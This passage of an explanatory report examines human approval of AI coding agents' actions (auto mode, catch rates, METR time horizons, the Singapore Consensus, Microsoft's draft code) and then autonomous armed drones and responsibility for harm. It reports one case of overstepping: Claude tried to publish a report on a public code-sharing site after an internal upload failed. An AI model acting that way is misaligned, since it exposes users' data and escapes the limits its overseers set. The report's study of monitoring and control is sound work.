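The figures for flagged sessions come from real use in May and June 2026, but they are harder to interpret. They cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, and a model then graded the harm. For example, if the system flagged 100 of 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm at the reported rates. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall, despite its lower percentage among flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

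The Apollo and Trajectory Labs tests measured how well the automated reviewer resists attack but did not compare it with a human reviewer. In the Trajectory Labs tests, an average of 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection.

Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it benefits when people leave agents running for longer. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. In tests on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the automated reviewer missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. The reviewer also blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

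Anthropic said in that post that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. When it made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule shows when an approval prompt is worth its cost. The software should ask if:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action would cause harm, d is the chance that the reviewer would catch it, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and c is the cost of asking.

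The rule follows from comparing the two options. If the software doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the expected loss is c plus the harm that the reviewer misses, p × (1 − d) × L. Asking therefore reduces the expected harm by p × d × L but adds c.

As an illustration, suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss. Asking costs $0.75, which is 30 seconds of a developer's time at $90 an hour. Only the catch rates in the second, third and fifth rows come from measurements, those in Anthropic's experiment:

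| Chance that the reviewer catches the harm | Value of asking | Worth $0.75? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.50 | Yes |
| 17% (early in a session) | $0.85 | Yes |
| 13.6% (average) | $0.68 | No |
| 10% | $0.50 | No |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | $0.25 | No |

An approval prompt that is worth showing at the start of a session may not be worth showing an hour later. Each prompt can also make the user less attentive to the next one.

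Suppose a session contains 90 trivial actions and 10 serious ones, and each serious action has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $5,000 loss. If the software requests approval for all 100 actions and the reviewer catches 10 per cent of the harm, the prompts save about $50 and cost $75. If it requests approval only for the serious ones and the reviewer catches 17 per cent, the prompts save $85 and cost $7.50. Adding the trivial prompts makes the user worse off, even though the reviewer might have caught something at any one of them.

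An automated reviewer reduces the value of also asking a person. In the experiment, the automated reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six of those, or about 5 per cent. With the automated reviewer in place, asking a person about the $5,000 action would be worth about three cents, while asking about an action that could cost $500,000 would be worth about $2.75. This supports Anthropic's advice to keep human review for high-stakes changes.

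A low catch rate means that a prompt is a poor safeguard, so the designer should look for another rather than let a dangerous action go ahead unchecked. The software could forbid the action, confine it to a sandbox, or make it easy to undo, which would reduce L. A clearer prompt could also raise d. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

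The rule also has limits. Nobody knows p precisely for a new kind of action, and a user who counts only their own losses in L will ask for too few prompts. L should also include harm to other people, such as customers whose data an agent might expose.

In practice, people seem to decide how much to supervise an agent partly by temperament. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. The study used a plain five-point scale because people in a pilot study had struggled with Feng and colleagues' five roles. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1 per cent. Under the rule, supervision would instead depend mainly on the action and its possible consequences.

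Developers' preferences about when an agent should stop are closer to the rule. In the same survey, 65 per cent wanted it to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to check when the instructions were ambiguous.

*Hedwig* (2026) proposes a coding agent that uses a developer's earlier responses to learn when to ask. This could remove many pointless prompts. But if the developer has been approving without reading, the agent may learn that dangerous actions are acceptable. To avoid this, it would need to tell considered approvals from reflexive ones, perhaps by checking whether the developer opened the changes first.

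### Why step-by-step approval does not scale

The number of actions to approve grows as agents take on larger tasks. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled human would need to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizons for mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

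Suppose an agent takes one action for every three minutes that a human would have spent on the task. A 27-hour task then involves 540 actions, and approving them at 30 seconds each would take four and a half hours. If time horizons continue to double every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times as long in a year, and approving every action in a 270-hour task would take 45 hours. In either case, the reviewer would pass 50 prompts early in the task, and after that many, the testers caught only one dangerous command in 20.

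The number of actions per task is a guess, and time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 amounts to about four months of growth, so the problem may arrive slightly earlier or later.

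A time horizon also doesn't show that an agent can work without supervision. A model fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon. Someone still has to check which attempts failed, and a failed attempt may already have done damage.

Usage records suggest where people could review agents more efficiently. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change.

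Approving a plan fits this division of labour better than approving every command. If reading the plan for the 540-action task takes ten minutes, the user saves more than four hours and uses knowledge that the agent may lack. But the agent may not keep to the plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51 per cent of developers said they commonly intervened because an agent had changed more than they requested. It therefore makes sense to approve the plan, then require separate approval for any departure from it and for the few actions that could do serious harm.

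### The Singapore Consensus

Approving plans and selected actions is close to what an international group of experts has recommended. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) led the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on AI agents lists human oversight among its ten principles.

The principle is based on the view that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. It calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It also includes monitoring by a person who can intervene, reviewing actions in batches, and using AI to help with oversight. Singapore's guidance, which the report cites, lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits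 set by the user.

The principle also calls for "graduated autonomy", meaning that an agent earns more freedom by performing reliably. This is sensible, but it takes a long record to justify much freedom, and a new model would have to start a new record. An agent that has completed 1,000 similar actions without causing harm could still have a harm rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. With a possible loss of $5,000 and a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of the harm, asking for approval could still be worth about $2 per action. After 10,000 harmless actions, it would be worth at most about 20 cents.

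A separate principle, interruptibility, requires that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. Reversal is the hardest of these to guarantee. Bengio and colleagues say that the stop mechanism should operate outside the agent's reasoning so that the agent can't tamper with it.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has approached the same problem through the model's behaviour. In September 2026, it published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for its models and asked for comments. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to keep humans in meaningful control and would guide the development of models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under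 Human Control*, 2026).

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well a model would follow it.

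The rule about failing matters for approval gates because a refusal achieves little if the agent finds another way to do the same thing. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. An agent following Microsoft's draft should have reported the failed upload instead of trying another site.

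Designers have good reason both to train a model to accept shutdown and to build a separate stop mechanism, because the two protect against different failures. Training can prevent an agent from looking for ways to keep working, but it may not fully succeed. A separate mechanism can stop an agent however it was trained, but only if somebody notices in time that it needs stopping.

### Does automated review remove the human?

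The main objection to automated review is that it takes people out of the decision. With manual approval, a person agrees to each action before it happens. In auto mode, one AI system checks another, and the user may learn of a mistake only after it has caused damage.

The reply is that people had already stopped making the decision, because they clicked "approve" out of habit. For routine commands, a prompt that nearly everyone approves without reading mostly gives a false impression of control. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer caught 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands. Also blocking those the human tester refused would have raised this only to 89.6 per cent.

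This reply is convincing for an average user late in a long session, but less so for a careful one. Someone who reads each command has information the software may lack, such as which database is critical to the company. The new default could lead such people to stop checking because the software no longer requires it.

If 1,000 developers each approve actions manually, one person's lapse affects one project, but if they all rely on the same automated reviewer, a flaw in it can let the same dangerous action through on every project. The risk is greater if the company that made the agent also made the reviewer, because the reviewer may miss the same problems the agent does.

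Removing prompts may also leave users less aware of what the agent is doing. Even by half-reading a prompt, a developer can learn that the agent has moved from editing files to changing a database. Wu and colleagues found that only 20 per cent of the developers they surveyed said they logged or audited agents' actions, so few have a substitute for the prompts. A short running summary that highlighted irreversible actions would provide some of the same information without stopping the work each time.

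On balance, the evidence favours automated review for routine actions, with human approval for plans and for the few actions that could cause large losses. It also gives some support to Anthropic's argument that governments should not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the independent survey also suggests that many of those approvals would provide little oversight.

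Anthropic would rather have rules focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. That is a better aim, but it is harder to verify than a record of approvals. Companies could test it by occasionally showing staff a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as in the experiment, and recording how many people refuse it. They could also have an agent in a sandbox start doing something it shouldn't, then measure how long its supervisor takes to notice and stop it.

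## Human authorisation of force by armed drones

Approval gates matter most for actions that nobody can reverse, such as killing someone. Enemies also try to cut the link between an armed drone and the person who approves its use of force.

### The stages of an attack

Military planners call the steps of an attack the "kill chain". If the target is an enemy supply truck, there are seven stages:

- Search: look along the roads where the truck might be.
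- Detect: notice an object that could be a vehicle.
- Identify: establish that it is an enemy military truck and not a farmer's lorry.
- Select: choose this truck from the possible targets.
- Authorise: decide that using force against it is lawful and justified, given who and what is nearby.
- Strike: steer into the truck and explode, or release a weapon.
- Assess: find out what the strike hit and whom it harmed.

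Authorisation, the decision whether to attack at all, is easily confused with selection, the choice of which target to attack. If software correctly selects an enemy truck parked beside a school, a person with authority should still refuse the strike.

### Where the human drops out

The table compares four ways of dividing these stages. It assumes that the drones in the third column have no working link after launch and that the jet pilot in the fourth approves every strike.

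| Stage | Remote piloting | Machine guidance in the final seconds | Human-drawn area | Crewed jet directing drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Human | Human | Drone | Drone |
| Detect | Human | Human | Drone | Drone |
| Identify | Human | Human | Drone | Drone, with the pilot checking |
| Select | Human | Human | Drone | Pilot |
| Authorise | Human | Human | Human, before launch | Pilot |
| Strike | Human | Drone | Drone | Drone |
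| Assess | Human | Human, if a camera can still see the target | Often nobody | Pilot and drone |

A remote pilot steers the drone while watching its video. Software may highlight objects on the screen, but the pilot can still turn the drone away in the last second before a strike.

In terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone into it during the final seconds of flight. If the software takes control 500 metres from a truck and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone hits the truck 18 seconds after the pilot's decision. Someone walking towards the truck covers about 25 metres in that time. The software can also lose the truck in smoke and lock on to another vehicle, so that the drone hits something nobody selected.

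With a human-drawn area, a person marks a zone on a map, specifies what the drone may attack there and launches it. This person therefore authorises force before anyone has seen a target. If the drone strikes half an hour after launch, someone on foot could have walked 2.5 kilometres into the zone by then.

The choice of area can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose a drone correctly recognises 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones:

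| Area | Military trucks | Civilian vehicles | Trucks recognised | Civilian vehicles mistaken for trucks | Civilian share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply road near the front | 95 | 5 | 90.25 | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| Town | 5 | 95 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 50% |

The same drone is about 180 times as likely to choose a civilian vehicle when it attacks in the town. The person who draws the area therefore decides much of the risk to civilians, and needs recent information about who is there.

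In the fourth arrangement, a pilot in a fighter jet gives tasks to uncrewed aircraft flying nearby. The US Air Force is developing such drones under the name Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The short link is harder to jam, but the pilot must also fly the jet. In earlier studies of supervisors, performance fell when workload reached 70 per cent. If flying takes up half of the pilot's time, only 20 per cent, or 12 seconds a minute, is left before the pilot reaches that level. If judging a proposed strike takes 12 seconds, the pilot can properly consider one a minute. With four drones each proposing one, the pilot would have to delay most of the proposals or approve them with little thought.

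### Why jamming moves decisions onto the aircraft

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone uses to receive commands. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so the link tends to fail as the drone approaches a target with a jammer nearby. If the pilot and the jammer transmit with equal power, a drone 9 kilometres from the pilot and 1 kilometre from the jammer receives the jammer's signal 81 times as strongly as the pilot's. Real radios have ways to resist jamming, such as changing frequency rapidly, but the defender still has the advantage of transmitting from closer to the drone.

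A drone without a communications link can't request approval. If it needs approval for every strike, the enemy can stop all its attacks by jamming the link. Each side therefore has a reason to build drones that can strike without approval.

Terminal guidance was the first widespread response to jamming, because the drone needs its link to the pilot only until the pilot has chosen a target. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, describes Ukrainian units using jamming-resistant drones that can finish an attack without a person. According to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), the Ukrainian and Russian armies are fielding drones that are increasingly able to fly, hunt and strike with little human control.

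Terminal guidance doesn't help if the link fails before the pilot has found a target. An army can instead control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect but which limits the drone's range. It can also program the drone with coordinates, which works poorly against anything that moves, or let the drone find and choose the target.

A fourth option is to call off the attack. Like a delivery drone, an armed drone could turn back or land in an empty field. Jamming is why commanders want drones that select their own targets, but it doesn't force commanders to let an attack continue.

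### What AI can run on a drone

Jamming also limits which AI models a drone can use. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines whether broadly capable models could fly drones where internet access is unreliable or absent. The most capable models need computers too large for a small drone, so the drone has to reach them over a link that the enemy can jam. Smaller models fit on board but can do less.

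GovAI found that neither small, narrow models nor large, general-purpose ones yet match human drone pilots. Small models respond quickly but can't handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can use more context, but they are too slow for many tasks and haven't been shown to work reliably in changing conditions. GovAI expects militaries to put sophisticated autonomy first on a few large, expensive aircraft and on drones that rely on remote computers.

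GovAI estimates that, if current trends continue, models as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones. The forecast is about memory and hardware, and a model that fits on a drone may still be too slow or unreliable to use in combat. The best models in data centres will also have improved by then.

However, drones don't need such models to attack without a pilot. Software that recognises one kind of object is enough, and it can run on a cheap computer. GovAI says the most widely used chips for this purpose are Nvidia's Jetsons, which China and Russia also use. More capable models might help a drone recognise that an ambulance is collecting wounded people, but armies can field cruder systems without that ability.

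GovAI recommends that the US military keep training large numbers of drone pilots and develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions. It also suggests that leading AI companies consider giving vetted defence firms access to coding tools with fewer restrictions. These tools would speed up the development of weapons that nobody yet has a good way to evaluate, so this suggestion conflicts with the call for testing unless the tests come first.

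### The Ukrainian test

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a Ukrainian test two years earlier. Its source was the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said.

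Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that, in a one-off test, ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died.

The later reports repeat this account without adding independent evidence. Small Wars Journal qualified it with "if true", and the German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presented it as an arms manufacturer's claim. The claim is plausible because the technology existed, but it comes only from the drone's maker, which may gain customers from such a story.

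If the account is accurate, the drones had little to identify, because an instruction to attack everything in an area doesn't require software to tell soldiers from civilians, or fighting soldiers from surrendering ones. The people who launched the drones had to be certain that nobody in the area was protected by the laws of war, and they had to be right for as long as the drones were flying.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

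Investigators have found more physical evidence about a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer reported the case in The New York Times (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*), based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. People had programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it was to choose its exact target, probably propane tanks. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

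Several findings led the investigators to conclude that no pilot was in control:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six was transmitting no radio signals. This makes radio piloting very unlikely.
- They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. These can run image-recognition software, but they could also serve only for navigation.
- Ukrainian officials said the computer's memory was unencrypted and contained pictures of the terrain, along with code listing the kinds of object to attack. This is the best evidence that the drone was choosing a target and not just flying to fixed coordinates.

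Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but the photographs showed computers from two other drones that had not exploded. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The evidence that Russia was testing self-targeting drones in the city is therefore strong, but the evidence that this drone was one of them depends more on Ukrainian investigators, who represent one side in the war.

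Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system.

The deaths also do not show that the software chose the wrong target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building on its way to the tanks. This could also happen to a human pilot. People made the more basic decision to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

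Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also running tests in Russian-annexed Crimea of AI that selects targets independently. Meduza wrote in August that no deaths from the test attacks had been reported.

### The Swedish trial

In September, Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone in a trial connected with NATO had also relied on a human-drawn map when it chose a target and successfully bombed it.

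Hitting one target shows that the stages can work together without a person choosing the target. It is very weak evidence of reliability, because a single success is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. Testing whether the drone would avoid hitting the wrong targets would require many flights over areas containing civilian vehicles, decoys and people moving in and out.

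### The US rule

The US Department of Defense regulates these weapons through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person can exercise judgement without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

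The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, so weapons with terminal guidance are normally semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A drone that chooses targets inside an area set by a person is therefore autonomous, even if a supervisor can watch and override it.

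Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the military fields them. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but lawyers must still review the weapon.

The 2012 version barred a semi-autonomous drone that lost its link, for example through jamming, from attacking targets that no authorised person had selected. But a developer who wants a drone to attack such targets can design it as an autonomous weapon and submit it for review. The directive therefore allows delegation if senior officials approve it.

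It is also an internal policy, which the department can change without new legislation. The defence act for 2024 requires the department to tell Congress about any change within 30 days.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments prefer a different standard, "meaningful human control". The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which set two conditions:

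- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

These conditions were adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Neither condition requires someone to press a button for each strike. A pilot who approves targets from a blurred image in two seconds may have less meaningful control than an engineer and a commander who have carefully limited what a weapon can do.

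Suppose a commander draws an area around a supply road and allows a drone to attack military trucks there for 30 minutes. The commander wants to stop the trucks, but also has reasons not to attack one that is carrying wounded soldiers, has a surrendering crew, or is surrounded by refugees. The drone tracks the reason to attack if it recognises trucks well. It tracks the reasons not to attack only if its software can detect these situations and hold back, which is much harder than recognising a truck.

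The commander can reduce this problem by choosing an area where such reasons seldom arise. A drone that attacks warships of a known type in an otherwise empty stretch of sea has fewer situations to distinguish. But a ship there may still surrender or be rescuing survivors, so a smaller area and a shorter time limit help but do not fully satisfy the tracking condition.

Tracing seems easier to satisfy because the commander who drew the area is an obvious person to start with, but it also requires understanding. A commander who knows only that the drone "attacks trucks" may not know that it confuses buses with trucks at dusk. The engineer may know this but not that the commander plans to use the drone near a bus station at that hour. In that case, the condition fails unless someone makes sure that they share what they know.

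The Ukrainian test would satisfy the tracing condition better than the tracking condition. People who launch drones with orders to destroy everything in an area understand the intended result very well. But the drones, as Kokhanovskyy described them, would not respond to any reason for sparing someone.

In Zaporizhzhia, the drone apparently followed the goal its users had given it but did not respond adequately to the building in its way. Its users could foresee that an explosion at a petrol station might kill bystanders. Better tracking of their goal would not have made the attack acceptable, because the goal itself was the problem. Meaningful control helps connect an attack to human decisions, but it doesn't make those decisions lawful or humane.

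The two conditions are also hard for outsiders to check. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that when a drone operates without a link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. The computers recovered in Zaporizhzhia are a partial exception, because investigators could read what the drones had learned to attack. An army could fit its drones with protected recorders, but the explosion might destroy them, and the enemy would usually find any that survived.

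### The military case for delegation

The most practical argument for delegation is that it lets attacks continue and protects soldiers. Jamming can defeat a piloted drone, and Kramer notes that drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets. A drone that needs no pilot during the attack avoids both problems, and one person can launch many such drones.

Opponents can reply that terminal guidance already solves part of this problem while leaving the choice of target to a person. This is a good answer where the pilot can find the target before the link fails, but less so for targets deep behind heavy jamming, where the alternatives are a fibre-optic cable, fixed coordinates or no attack.

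Supporters also argue that a weapon with a camera and AI can be safer than one without. An artillery shell can't avoid a bus that arrives at the target after the shell is fired, but a drone might recognise the bus and turn away. According to Kramer, some experts think future weapons should be required to carry AI for this reason.

The strength of that argument depends on what the drone replaces. The drone may be better than a shell fired into the same street, but not better than a drone whose pilot can see the bus. Cheaper attacks may also become more frequent. If 5 per cent of artillery attacks harm civilians, 100 attacks cause five such incidents. If only 1 per cent of drone attacks harm civilians but the army launches 1,000 of them, they cause ten.

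Militaries can also let AI abort a strike without letting it choose the target. A drone could attack only the truck that a person selected, and abort if its software detected a bus nearby. This would provide much of the safety benefit while delegating less to the AI, although an enemy might learn to protect trucks by parking them near buses or painting them to look like buses.

### The humanitarian case against it

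Critics object first that machine-learning systems are unpredictable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can fully predict or explain these systems' choices in advance, but the laws of war require attackers to take precautions before striking. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes those laws, has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

Defenders of delegation can reply that human soldiers are unpredictable too, that an army can test software thousands of times before using it, and that commanders can restrict the software to objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships. This reply is strong for a narrow task in a controlled area but weak in a city, where whether an object is a lawful target often depends on how people are using it, and where the enemy keeps changing its methods to make the test results unreliable.

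The second objection is that a person who draws an area makes one decision in place of many. The law treats each attack as the result of a particular decision, and attackers are expected to verify their targets. A person who authorises a category of object has not verified any individual target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone "selected a target category, not a victim". This can leave a gap in responsibility when an attack goes wrong.

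Authorising a drone to attack within an area that a human has drawn partly resembles existing practice. Commanders already authorise attacks on targets they can't see, for instance when long-range artillery fires at a position that a scout reported an hour earlier. But someone has seen that position and judged it to be military, whereas the drone may be the first to identify a target in its area.

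The case for delegation is therefore strongest for clearly military objects, in places without civilians and for short periods, and it weakens with each of these limits that an army removes. But jamming is most intense where the fighting is, and much of the fighting is in or near towns.

### The Geneva conference

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. The countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

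Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted such negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked the negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for resisting stronger language.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might see it less favourably. Countries now have a task and a date for it, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can still block an agreement in 2028. The members developing the weapons have the most reason to do so.

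A treaty would also have to deal with jammed drones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the draft text from the convention's expert group covers human control before and during the use of a weapon. Once a drone loses its link, only the decisions people made before launch can count as control. A useful rule would therefore limit those decisions, for example by capping the area and flight time, restricting target types and requiring recent evidence that civilians are absent.

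Supporters of binding rules could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty.

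## Who answers when a lightly supervised system causes harm

After an accident, "who is responsible?" can mean who is to blame, who must pay, or who must explain what happened. People are to blame if they acted badly enough to deserve criticism or punishment. Payment compensates the victim, whether or not anyone acted badly. An explanation tells the victim what happened and helps others prevent similar accidents.

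Different people may be responsible for causing an accident, paying for the damage and explaining what happened. Suppose a delivery drone's motor fails without warning and the drone falls through a greenhouse roof. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner pay for damage on the ground without proof of negligence. Accident investigators may explain the failure, but under ICAO's rules they work only to prevent accidents and do not assign blame or liability.

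### The responsibility gap

The best-known philosophical argument on this subject is about blame. Andreas Matthias set it out for machines that learn in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline, it runs:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
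2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned, so its makers and users can't fully predict or control it.
3. The machine can't be to blame either. Sparrow's reason is that nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
4. When a learning machine does harm that nobody intended, there may therefore be nobody to blame.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill. Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion about war, arguing that using these weapons would be unethical because an army may fight only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.

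Sparrow considered the objection that the commander is to blame, just as a commander who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss and answers for the result. Sparrow thought this comparison fails when a weapon chooses its own targets, because the commander no longer determines whom it attacks.

The second step is the weakest, because people can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. Suppose a company makes 1,000 drone deliveries a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. Nobody can predict which flight will injure someone, but the chance of at least one injury is about 31 per cent in a year and 97 per cent in ten years. The company can foresee that risk, and it decides how many flights to make and how many supervisors to employ.

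Marcus Schulzke similarly replied to Sparrow in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that the military chain of command already shares responsibility between the people who develop a weapon and those who decide how to use it. This argument works well for known weaknesses. If the commander in the earlier bus station example had been told about the drone's weakness and launched it anyway, they would have knowingly accepted the risk.

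It works less well when no reasonable test would have found the failure, but then it may be right that nobody is to blame, as with the drone's motor. Blame is harder to assign when many people each made a small decision that looked reasonable. An engineer accepts a 1 per cent error rate, a manager gives each supervisor two more drones, and a supervisor trusts a display that has always been right. The result may be dangerous even though none of them seems to deserve punishment.

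Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of sufficiently high rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, even without having caused the particular harm. Signing such an agreement can create a duty to pay and explain, although it can't make an innocent person guilty. Someone who is about to sign also has a strong reason to ask for test results first.

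Zheng and colleagues apply a similar principle at ExxonMobil, that an agent should have no more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for. They also describe how the typical failure changes as permission increases. At the lowest level, the person who called on the agent corrects its mistake. At the fourth of their five levels, failures usually come from the goals and limits that people set beforehand. At the highest level, the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable.

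### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system causes harm, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She compared that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, in her account, and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

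One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts stressed the control room staff's mistakes. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The staff thought the light meant the valve was shut. Blaming the staff overlooks the people who designed the panel.

Matthias and Sparrow worried about a responsibility gap, in which there would be no one to blame, while Elish worried that the wrong person would be blamed. Both can happen in one accident if the people with the most influence over the risk are too far from the harm for anyone to connect them with it.

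### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Behind the wheel sat a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB, which also investigated the Nogales drone crash, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but waited another second before braking, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber also kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched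 off whenever its own software was driving.

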